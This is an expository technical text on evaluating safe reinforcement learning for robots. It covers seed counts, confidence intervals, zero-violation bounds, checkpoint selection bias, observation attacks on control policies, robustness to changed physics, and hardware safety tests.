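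In these experiments the filter is a permanent part of the system, so comparing returns with the filter on is reasonable. But a paper that uses TD3 with an added filter as a baseline could make that baseline look weak just by putting the filter in the wrong place.

### How to compare methods with different assumptions

Comparing CPO with a filter that needs a model is useful because someone building a robot may have to choose between them. Krasowski and colleagues explain that methods that treat safety as a soft constraint need no explicit model but can be unsafe during training, while hard guarantees need a model that covers all the safety-relevant behaviour of the robot and its surroundings, including the worst disturbances. If such a model is available, there is little reason to withhold it from the filter just to make the comparison equal.

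Prior knowledge can raise the return as well as the safety score. In the quadrotor experiments of Krasowski and colleagues, filtered agents that were penalized whenever the filter intervened earned more reward than the average unfiltered agent. The task was to hover at a fixed point, and staying in the safe region also keeps the quadrotor near that point. The benefit might disappear on a task where the best route passes close to unsafe states.

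A useful comparison therefore starts with a list of the information given to each method, including the safe region, the dynamics and the size of the possible errors. Where possible, it should also include a version of the baseline with the same help. In the vehicle experiment, adding the correction to CPO would show how much of the advantage came from the correction and how much from the learning algorithm. Making the estimate of the steering strength progressively worse would show how accurate it must be for the zero-violation method to keep violations at zero.

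Each method should also get the same number of trial configurations or the same computing time for tuning, rather than identical settings. If a method is meant to learn on a physical robot, violations during tuning should count toward its total, because a method that needs 15 trial runs to find a safe setting has not learned safely, even if its final run has no violations.

The final policies then need to be tested in the same environment variant, with the same episode length and termination rule. Any filter should be on for one set of episodes and off for another, unless removing it would make no sense in practice. Krasowski and colleagues controlled for another difference by giving all three of their filter types the same set of safe states, so that no filter could do better just by having a looser definition of safety.

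Finally, every method needs a score under both constraints. For the vehicle, the scores are the average discounted cost and the share of time in unsafe states, for both CPO and the zero-violation method. CPO might meet its cost limit and still enter unsafe states in a few episodes. That would be acceptable if the danger were tyre wear, and the designer would not have to build a model. CPO would be unsuitable, however, if one unsafe state could roll the vehicle over.

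## How many seeds and episodes does a safety claim need?

A safety score is uncertain because another training seed could have produced a safer or more dangerous policy, and other test episodes could have given the same policy a higher or lower cost. Running more test episodes measures one policy more precisely, but doesn't show how safe the policies from other seeds would be.

Suppose a researcher trains S policies and tests each for n episodes. Let σ_seed be the standard deviation of mean cost between policies, and σ_ep the standard deviation of episode cost within one policy. The standard error of the average cost is then

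$$
\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{S\,n}}.
$$

With invented values of σ_seed = 10 and σ_ep = 40, the results are:

| Policies | Episodes per policy | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 6.2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 3.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 300 | 2.9 |

Ten times as much testing barely helps with three policies, because most of the uncertainty comes from the seeds.

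Someone who plans to deploy one policy needs to test it for many episodes and can ignore the other seeds. A claim that an algorithm produces safe policies needs many seeds, because it also covers policies that nobody has trained yet. In a simulator, training more seeds usually takes more compute than running more test episodes. Tomilin and colleagues test each final CRAX policy for 128 episodes, which adds at most 256,000 steps to a training run of 500 million.

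### How much the seed matters

To find out how many seeds they needed, Tomilin and colleagues trained eight methods with 20 seeds on each of the eight Level 1 tasks and calculated 95% confidence intervals for the final reward and cost. Averaged over tasks, methods and both scores, half the interval's width was about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

For a mean cost of 20, those percentages would give intervals of 2 to 38, 12 to 28, and 15.6 to 24.4. Only the five-seed interval lies entirely below a budget of 25. These intervals are rough because the percentages combine reward with cost, and cost alone may vary more or less.

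Part of the steep early drop comes from the usual formula for such intervals, which multiplies the standard deviation between seeds by about 9.0 for two seeds, 2.5 for three, 1.2 for five and 0.7 for ten. The multiplier is so large for two or three seeds because so few runs give a poor estimate of the true spread.

The half-width also varied by task. With ten seeds, it was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. With 20 seeds, it was still about 30% on the hardest tasks because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy.

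Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main results. That is enough to tell a cost of 15 from a budget of 25 on most tasks, but not to settle close cases. For example, P3O counts as unsafe on one combination of task and level with an average cost of 25.2. Even an interval of ±5% would run from 23.9 to 26.5, which includes the budget.

An interval can also be narrow by chance. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to have similar results and later runs differed. The formula uses only the spread among the runs so far, so it does not account for a type of failure that none of them had. If one training run in five produces an unsafe policy, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all be safe and an 11% chance that ten will.

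The tuning experiments on Point Push used three seeds per setting. Lowering the clip more than doubled the returns of three methods, which is unlikely to be chance. FOCOPS also gained about three points when run without the entropy bonus, but a gain that small could easily be chance.

One policy can be enough to refute a general claim. Yun and colleagues trained a quadrotor policy through their safety layer, then tested it with the layer removed. The policy broke the safety constraint in all 1,000 episodes. This shows that training through the layer does not always make the network safe on its own, but not how often the network would be unsafe with other seeds.

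### What zero violations can establish

A policy that has no violations in testing may still have some probability p of a violation in any one episode. If n test episodes are independent, the chance of seeing no violation is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$
(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.
$$

If p were higher than this, fewer than one test in twenty would come out clean. The same calculation works for any event that either happens in an episode or doesn't, such as a collision or a cost above budget. These are the limits for some published test sizes, if none of the episodes had a violation:

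| Test | Episodes per policy | Upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| Kushwaha and Biron | 10 | 26% |
| Tetteh and Fleming | 100 | 3.0% |
| Tomilin and colleagues | 128 | 2.3% |
| Yun and colleagues | 1,000 | 0.30% |

Kushwaha and Biron's filter had zero violations on the cart-and-pole tasks, in tests of three policies per task with ten episodes each. For any one policy, ten episodes without a violation are compatible with violations in as many as a quarter of episodes. Pooling the 30 episodes lowers this upper limit to 9.5%, but only for the average of the three policies. Counting time steps instead of episodes would give a much larger sample, but consecutive steps are not independent, because a cart near the edge of its track at one step is still near it at the next.

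A test with few episodes can easily miss failures. In one of Yun and colleagues' experiments, a simulated vehicle has to stay in its lane while following a path that leaves the lane. Model predictive shielding, a filter that switches to a recovery policy when it cannot confirm that an action is safe, kept the vehicle safe in 97.8% of episodes. A ten-episode test of a policy with that success rate would find no violations about 80% of the time.

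Showing that violations occur in fewer than one episode in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in 1,000 episodes raises the upper limit on the violation rate from 0.30% to 0.47%. These limits hold only if future episodes come from the same distribution as the test episodes.

Sample size can also limit a mathematical guarantee. Kushwaha and Biron's filter uses a learned model, so it adds a safety margin to cover the model's prediction errors, which they estimate from 2,000 recorded steps. A 1,000-step episode with two constraints requires 2,000 checks. For a 98% chance that no error exceeds the margin during the episode, their method allows each check a failure probability of 0.02/2,000, or one in 100,000. They calculate that this would take roughly 100,000 recorded steps.

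In the experiments, the margin is set so that about 5% of the recorded errors exceed it, so it is treated as a diagnostic rather than a certificate for a whole episode.

### Why 10,000 episodes can amount to ten tests

Yun and colleagues trained ten policies with each method and tested each policy for 1,000 episodes, or 10,000 episodes per method. In their harder task, a quadrotor has to follow a vertical loop without crossing a three-metre ceiling, although the top of the loop is above it. CPO's policies were safe in 70.0% of their episodes. If those episodes were independent tests of CPO, the 95% interval would be about 69% to 71%.

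However, at least one of the ten policies was safe in none of its 1,000 episodes. Episodes from the same policy tend to have the same outcome, so each extra one adds little information about the algorithm. A standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent tests:

$$
N_{\text{effective}}=\frac{S\,n}{1+(n-1)\rho},
$$

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two episodes with the same policy. If every policy is either always safe or always unsafe, ρ is 1 and the 10,000 episodes are worth ten tests. CPO's published figures fit seven policies that were always safe and three that never were. Seven successes in ten tests give an interval of about 35% to 93%.

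The zero-violation limit also applies to seeds. If ten seeds all produce safe policies, up to 26% of future training runs could still produce an unsafe one. If only three seeds were trained and all were safe, the limit is 63%.

In the lane-keeping task, SAC trained with a high penalty and Yun and colleagues' own method were each safe in all 10,000 episodes. The average failure probability of each method's ten policies is therefore below about 0.03%, but for both methods the test alone still allows up to 26% of seeds to be unsafe. Yun and colleagues also have a proof that rules out unsafe seeds for their method if the proof's assumptions hold, while the penalty method has no such proof.

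Reusing test conditions reduces the variety further. In a version of the quadrotor task with two added walls, Yun and colleagues tested all ten policies from the same 1,000 starting states. This makes the policies easier to compare, but a dangerous starting state outside that set would go unnoticed for all ten.

### The interquartile mean

An interquartile mean discards the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring quarters of the runs and averages the rest, so one unusually good or bad run has little effect on it. This is useful for describing typical performance, but in a safety score the discarded runs may be the dangerous ones.

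Yun and colleagues report an interquartile mean of 83.3% for CPO on the quadrotor, based on ten policies. The interquartile mean drops a quarter of the policies from each end, which here is 2.5, rounded down to two. If three policies are never safe and seven always are, this removes two unsafe policies and two safe ones. The remaining six average 83.3%, matching the reported figure, compared with 70.0% for all ten. If only two policies had been unsafe, the interquartile mean would have been 100%.

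The interquartile mean can also understate safety. SAC-Lagrangian was safe in 30.0% of all lane-keeping episodes, but its interquartile mean was 16.7%. Both figures are consistent with three safe policies and seven unsafe ones, with two of each discarded to compute the interquartile mean.

Yun and colleagues avoid relying on the interquartile mean alone. Their main tables also give the share of all episodes that were safe and the largest violation in any episode, and an appendix adds the result for the worst seed. These are some of the quadrotor results:

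| Method | Interquartile mean | All episodes | Worst seed | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, low penalty | 45.5% | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 100% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.3% | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m |
| CPO | 83.3% | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m |
| Yun and colleagues' method | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0 m |

SAC with a high penalty has a perfect interquartile mean, but the other columns show rare violations of at most a few millimetres. CPO has a higher share of safe episodes than SAC-Lagrangian or SAC with a low penalty, yet it also has the largest violation.

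These safety scores don't measure whether the quadrotor flew the loop. CPO's typical position error was 10.6 metres on a loop with a radius of 1.5 metres. The task sets a maximum height but no minimum, so a quadrotor that drops counts as safe.

### Tail costs from ten episodes

An estimate of CVaR at 10% from 100 episodes uses only the ten highest costs. Its standard error is approximately

$$
\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{s^2+(1-\alpha)(\text{CVaR}-q)^2}{\alpha N}},
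$$

where α is 0.1, N is the number of episodes, q is the cost at which the worst tenth begins, and s is the standard deviation within that tenth. The second term allows for chance in how many severe episodes the test happens to include. With a CVaR of 130, a q of 50 and an s of 60, the standard error is about 31, so the 95% interval runs from roughly 70 to 190.

Even with an error of that size, the navigation policies in Tetteh and Fleming's main table would still exceed the budget of 25, since their tail costs are all at least 110. Their one Walker2d run with a tail cost of 28.3 is much closer to the budget, and ten episodes are too few to tell whether it exceeds it.

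The formula works poorly when severe episodes are very rare. Suppose 1% of episodes have a cost of 500 and the rest have a cost of zero, so the true CVaR is 50. A test of 100 episodes has a 37% chance of including no severe episode, which would give an estimate of zero. With 1,000 episodes, the chance of an estimate at or below 25 is about 7%.

Tetteh and Fleming average the CVaRs of separate training runs, so their figures describe the tail of a typical policy but can understate the tail risk of deploying a policy from a randomly chosen seed. If three policies have constant costs of 5, 5 and 60, their average CVaR is 23.3, but the worst tenth of all their episodes has a mean cost of 60. With only one run, as for SAC-Lagrangian on PointGoal2, they cannot estimate how much the seed matters.

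### Choosing a checkpoint

Researchers often save copies of the policy, called checkpoints, during training and later pick the one that scores best on a set of test episodes. That score overstates how well the chosen checkpoint performs.

Suppose a run has 20 checkpoints, each with a 10% chance of a violation per episode. In a ten-episode test, each checkpoint has a 35% chance of no violations, so about seven will have none. A researcher who picks one of those and reports the same ten episodes will claim a violation rate of zero. In 1,000 new episodes, the same policy would have about 100 violations.

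Yun and colleagues use ten episodes per evaluation to choose one checkpoint for each seed, then test it separately for 1,000 episodes. The larger test removes selection bias from the reported score, but the choice is still based on ten episodes, which often can't distinguish a safe checkpoint from one that fails in a tenth of episodes. The score also reflects both training and checkpoint selection, so it is not directly comparable with the final-policy scores that Tomilin and colleagues report.

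Picking the best seed causes a similar bias. Yun and colleagues compared training through their safety layer with adding the layer to an ordinary policy afterwards. They trained ten policies through the layer and used the one with the most accurate tracking. Its velocity error was 0.63 metres per second, 44% lower than the ordinary policy's 1.12. The average error of all ten was 0.88, only 22% lower than the ordinary policy's. Repeating the comparison for every seed would show how much of the 44% came from choosing the best one.

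Choosing hyperparameters can also bias a safety score. If a researcher tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest cost over three seeds, some of its advantage is probably luck. Training again with the chosen setting on new seeds, and testing those policies on new episodes, gives a score free of this selection bias.

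## What does a benchmark score say about changed conditions and real robots?

A standard safety score is measured in the same simulator the policy trained in. The floor layout may be new in every test episode, but the robot's mass, motors and sensors are usually the same as in training. On a real robot, all three differ somewhat from the simulation.

### New layouts and new physics

Ray and colleagues designed Safety Gym's changing layouts to test generalisation, but the test layouts come from the same distribution as the training layouts. They did not reserve any kind of layout for testing, such as hazards in a ring around the goal, although their software allows this.

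They also propose two transfer experiments, neither of which changes the robot's physics. One moves the agent to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements, for example from Level 1 to Level 2. The other changes the task and keeps the safety requirements the same.

The control-engineering suite safe-control-gym can change the physics. Yuan and colleagues built in five kinds of variation:

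| What varies | How the suite varies it | A comparable problem on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | random draw | the robot starts slightly off its mark |
| Physical properties | random masses, pole length or moment of inertia | an unexpected load |
| Action | noise, a step or an impulse added to the command | an imprecise motor |
| Measurement | noise, a step or an impulse added to the reported state | a faulty sensor |
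| External force | a push on the robot's body | wind |

Noise is a new random error at every time step, a step disturbance is an offset that persists, and an impulse is a brief jolt. A persistent offset in a measurement can be dangerous because the controller gets no indication of the error. Suppose a sensor places the cart 5 centimetres further from the edge of its track than it is. A controller that stops the cart at a reading of 3 centimetres will leave it 2 centimetres over the edge. The evaluator has to compute the cost from the cart's true position, because the faulty reading would show no violation.

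Yuan and colleagues measured what share of the time several controllers violated constraints on the cart-and-pole task. Two learned from data but started with a physical model whose parameters were 150% too high. They needed far less training data to reduce violations than PPO with a safety layer, although all three ended with similar violation rates. Plain PPO also improved but did not match the model-based controllers.

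In a separate test, Yuan and colleagues changed the pole's length and added noise to the force on the cart. Training PPO on random pole lengths made it more robust. RAP, a method that trains against an opponent that disturbs the actions, performed well with noisy actions but less well with a changed pole length. Calling a policy "robust" therefore means little unless the disturbance is named. Yuan and colleagues present the results as plots and rankings, without a table of violation rates, so the size of the safety differences is hard to compare with other work.

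### Errors in what the robot observes

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied deliberate errors in a policy's observations. An attacker replaces the true state s with a false one, s̃, no further than a distance ε away. The robot's real position and the cost function do not change. Liu and colleagues propose two attacks:

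$$
\nu_{\text{cost}}(s)=\arg\max_{\lVert\tilde s-s\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],\qquad
\nu_{\text{reward}}(s)=\arg\max_{\lVert\tilde s-s\rVert\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big].
$$

Q_c and Q_r are the expected future cost and reward of taking action a in the true state. The first attack picks the false observation that leads to the most cost, and the second picks the one that leads to the most reward.

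An attack that increases reward can make a good policy unsafe. The optimal policy earns the highest return possible within the cost budget, so an attack that raises its return further must also push its cost over the budget. Anyone monitoring only the return would miss this and think the robot was doing unusually well.

Liu and colleagues also prove that, when breaking the constraint would earn more reward, an optimal policy has an average cost exactly equal to the budget. The proof allows the agent to switch between policies. Suppose the budget is 25, one policy has an average cost of 20, and a more rewarding policy has an average cost of 120. Using the more rewarding policy in 5% of episodes raises the average cost to 25 and earns more reward. An optimal policy therefore has no safety margin, so any error that increases its average cost puts it over budget.

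For a cost of at most 1 per step, they bound the discounted cost under attack by

$$
d+2L\varepsilon\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}+\frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(p_{\max}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).
$$

L measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with its observations, and p_max is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state in one step. The bound is lower for smooth policies that stay far from unsafe states, but it is very loose. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is informative only if the false observation changes action probabilities by less than about a quarter of a percentage point.

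In their experiments on continuous-control tasks, attacks designed to reduce reward did not always make policies unsafe, but the maximum-reward attack was highly effective. Policies trained against the new attacks were better at satisfying the constraint under attack. The attacks are close to worst-case tests because the attacker uses the policy and its estimates of future reward and cost to choose each error. Ordinary sensor faults are not aimed at the policy's weak points, so a policy that fails under attack may still tolerate random noise of the same size.

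### Changes in mass and friction

In *Robust Transfer of Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zubia, Simão and Jansen (2025) tested what happens when a robot's physics change after training. They trained policies called guides to move the Safety-Gymnasium Point robot around safely, with a bonus for covering distance but no goal to reach. They then scaled the robot's mass and friction independently, each by eight values from 0.5 to 1.5, which gave 64 combinations.

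Some guides trained with random noise mixed into their actions to prepare them for the change. A noise weight of 0.29 means the executed action was 71% the guide's choice and 29% noise. The table gives the highest expected cost among the 64 combinations, followed by the average over all of them.

| Noise weight in training | One hazard, budget 5 | Five hazards, budget 8 | Eight hazards and eight vases, budget 25 |
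|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 805; 317 | 863; 269 | 537; 89 |
| 0.12 | 874; 438 | 843; 179 | 90; 34 |
| 0.23 | 2.3; 0.2 | 91; 22 | 286; 127 |
| 0.29 | 3.2; 0.1 | 96; 18 | 859; 168 |

Most guides were safe with the original mass and friction, so a standard test would have missed the costs in the hundreds that occurred when mass and friction changed. On the task with one hazard, the guides trained with noise weights of 0.23 and 0.29 stayed within the cost budget for every combination of mass and friction tested. On the two harder tasks, even the average cost exceeded the budget for every guide, including those trained with other noise weights, an adversary or a bonus for random actions.

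The results do not show which amount of noise is best. Zubia and colleagues trained one batch of guides and warn against comparing noise levels. When they tested the bonus for random actions, they included another guide with the bonus weight set to zero. Its worst cost on the one-hazard task was 147 rather than 805. If the two guides had otherwise identical settings, results can vary greatly between training runs.

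They also prove that a guide will be safe in the new environment if it is safe under a wide enough range of dynamics in the old one. The theorem applies only when the possible changes are bounded, and an engineer can't use it to find out how far a particular robot is from its simulation. There is also no general formula for how much noise in training covers a given change.

The guides were meant to protect a second agent, the student, while it learned to reach goals. The student acted until it incurred a cost, and then the guide took over. Averaged over the 64 combinations, guides trained on random noise reduced one type of student's excess cost in its first epoch by 75% to 92%, compared with a student learning alone. In each guide's worst combination, the reduction was 6% to 71%.

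A guide that was safe under changed physics sometimes protected the student poorly. In the extreme case, a guide that never moves is safe at any mass but cannot lead a student out of a hazard. In the hardest conditions for the five-hazard task, with 1.5 times the mass and half the friction, a student was almost completely safe from the start with the 0.29 guide, but not with a guide trained without noise.

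### Does the cost represent harm?

A policy that stays within its cost budget under every disturbance may still be unsafe in ways the cost function doesn't count. Hazards in Safety Gym also have no physical effect, so the robot can drive through them unimpeded. A real pond or hot surface would change what the robot could do next, so a real robot may be unable to follow the rest of the simulated path after its first unsafe step.

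A hazard circle is a better model of a prohibited area, such as a walkway reserved for people, where entering is a violation even if it causes no harm. The cost then measures how well the robot follows a rule. The harm that the rule prevents depends on who is in the walkway and how fast the robot is moving, and the cost includes neither.

Speed limits have a similar weakness. CRAX's two stricter limits for Ant are about 75% and 50% of the first. They make the task progressively harder, but they are not evidence that injuries become likely at those speeds. A designer could also set the limit at half the speed an unconstrained agent reaches. This would ensure that the limit affects behaviour, but an algorithm that trained a faster agent would then raise the "safe" speed for the same robot. An injury threshold would depend on the robot's mass and shape and on what it might hit.

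The designers of these suites do not claim that the tasks reproduce real accidents. Ray and colleagues say that Safety Gym was inspired by practical safety problems in robotics but does not simulate them exactly. Its simple environments make it easier to identify why an algorithm fails. For example, Lagrangian methods that worked with the Point robot struggled with the Doggo robot, although unconstrained algorithms could make Doggo walk. This suggests that the difficulty is learning to walk and satisfy the constraint at the same time.

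Yuan and colleagues likewise favour problems complex enough to reveal a controller's faults but simple enough to make comparisons easy to understand. They acknowledge that experiments on real robots will eventually be important, but they chose simulation so that more researchers could take part.

This is a good defence of using simple tasks to compare algorithms. If one algorithm keeps the count of hazard steps within the limit and another does not, the first is better at that constrained problem, whatever the circles represent. A claim that a particular robot is safe also needs evidence that the count tracks harm and that the policy works on the hardware.

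### Tests on real robots

Ahn, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *ROBEL*, introduced two low-cost robots for reinforcement learning on hardware, a three-fingered hand called D'Claw and a four-legged walker called D'Kitty. They argue that simulators avoid many real-world difficulties by providing exact resets and instant, noise-free observations.

ROBEL counts three kinds of safety violation, based on the limits of the robot's joints:

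- **Position:** a joint comes within a set distance of either end of its range.
- **Velocity:** a joint moves faster than its limit.
- **Torque:** a motor exceeds its limit, which ROBEL checks through the electric current.

These limits relate more directly to damage than a painted circle does, although a position violation may be a near miss rather than a collision with the end stop. ROBEL is also stricter than a budget of 25, because a run counts as successful only if it has no violations. Ahn and colleagues found that two learning algorithms could make D'Claw turn an object at a steady speed but caused many violations, so they failed by this standard.

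Ahn and colleagues also recorded actual damage. One laboratory broke 19 motors in about 9,000 hours of training and another broke 10 in about 5,000, roughly one per 500 hours at each. These figures include early versions of the robots, so the final design may be more durable. They do not report whether runs with more violations broke more motors, so it is unclear whether violation counts predict damage.

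In a more recent hardware test, *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) measured safety while a robot arm learned to plug in a USB connector. An unsafe event was either a move into a prohibited region around the motherboard or excessive contact force. A continuous failure counted as one event, however long it lasted.

SEVI uses a safety critic that predicts risk and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. If either value is too high, a recovery policy takes control. The comparison method has the same recovery policy, but its critic predicts only risk, in the style of *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020). Each method trained in three separate three-hour sessions, with success measured in 50 attempts after each session. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over sessions.

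| Method | Unsafe events per session | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no safety filter | 56 ± 7 | 71% |
| SAC with a cost penalty | 37 ± 6 | 70% |
| Recovery baseline | 35 ± 3 | 68% |
| SEVI without uncertainty | 32 ± 5 | 66% |
| SEVI | 15 ± 4 | 83% |

SEVI had 57% fewer unsafe events than the recovery baseline, a gap much larger than the variation between sessions. Most of the improvement came from intervening when the critic was uncertain, since the version that ignored uncertainty did little better than the baseline. But SEVI still had 15 unsafe events in three hours, or one every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu state that the method does not guarantee zero violations.

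The count leaves out failures from before training began. Shithil and Liu used 50 successful and 50 failed runs to set the two thresholds, and the critic learned from further failures. If the 50 failed runs were on the arm, they outnumber the 41 events that SEVI avoided in one session compared with SERL. Collecting the failures would still be worthwhile over several sessions, or if doing so under supervision caused less damage.

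The hardware result covers one task, one arm and three sessions per method. In simulation, SEVI reduced unsafe events by 30% relative to the same kind of baseline when the task was removing a block from a stack, but by only 13% when it was moving a nut onto a peg. The size of the hardware improvement may therefore differ on other tasks.

The count of 15 also does not cover changed conditions. In a separate test, Shithil and Liu added unfamiliar objects and rearranged the cables around the USB port. The share of unsafe runs that the critic detected fell from 82% to 57%, still above the baseline critic's 51%. Shithil and Liu did not count unsafe events during learning under those conditions. Repeating the three-hour sessions with the rearranged cables would show how many of the missed warnings lead to violations.
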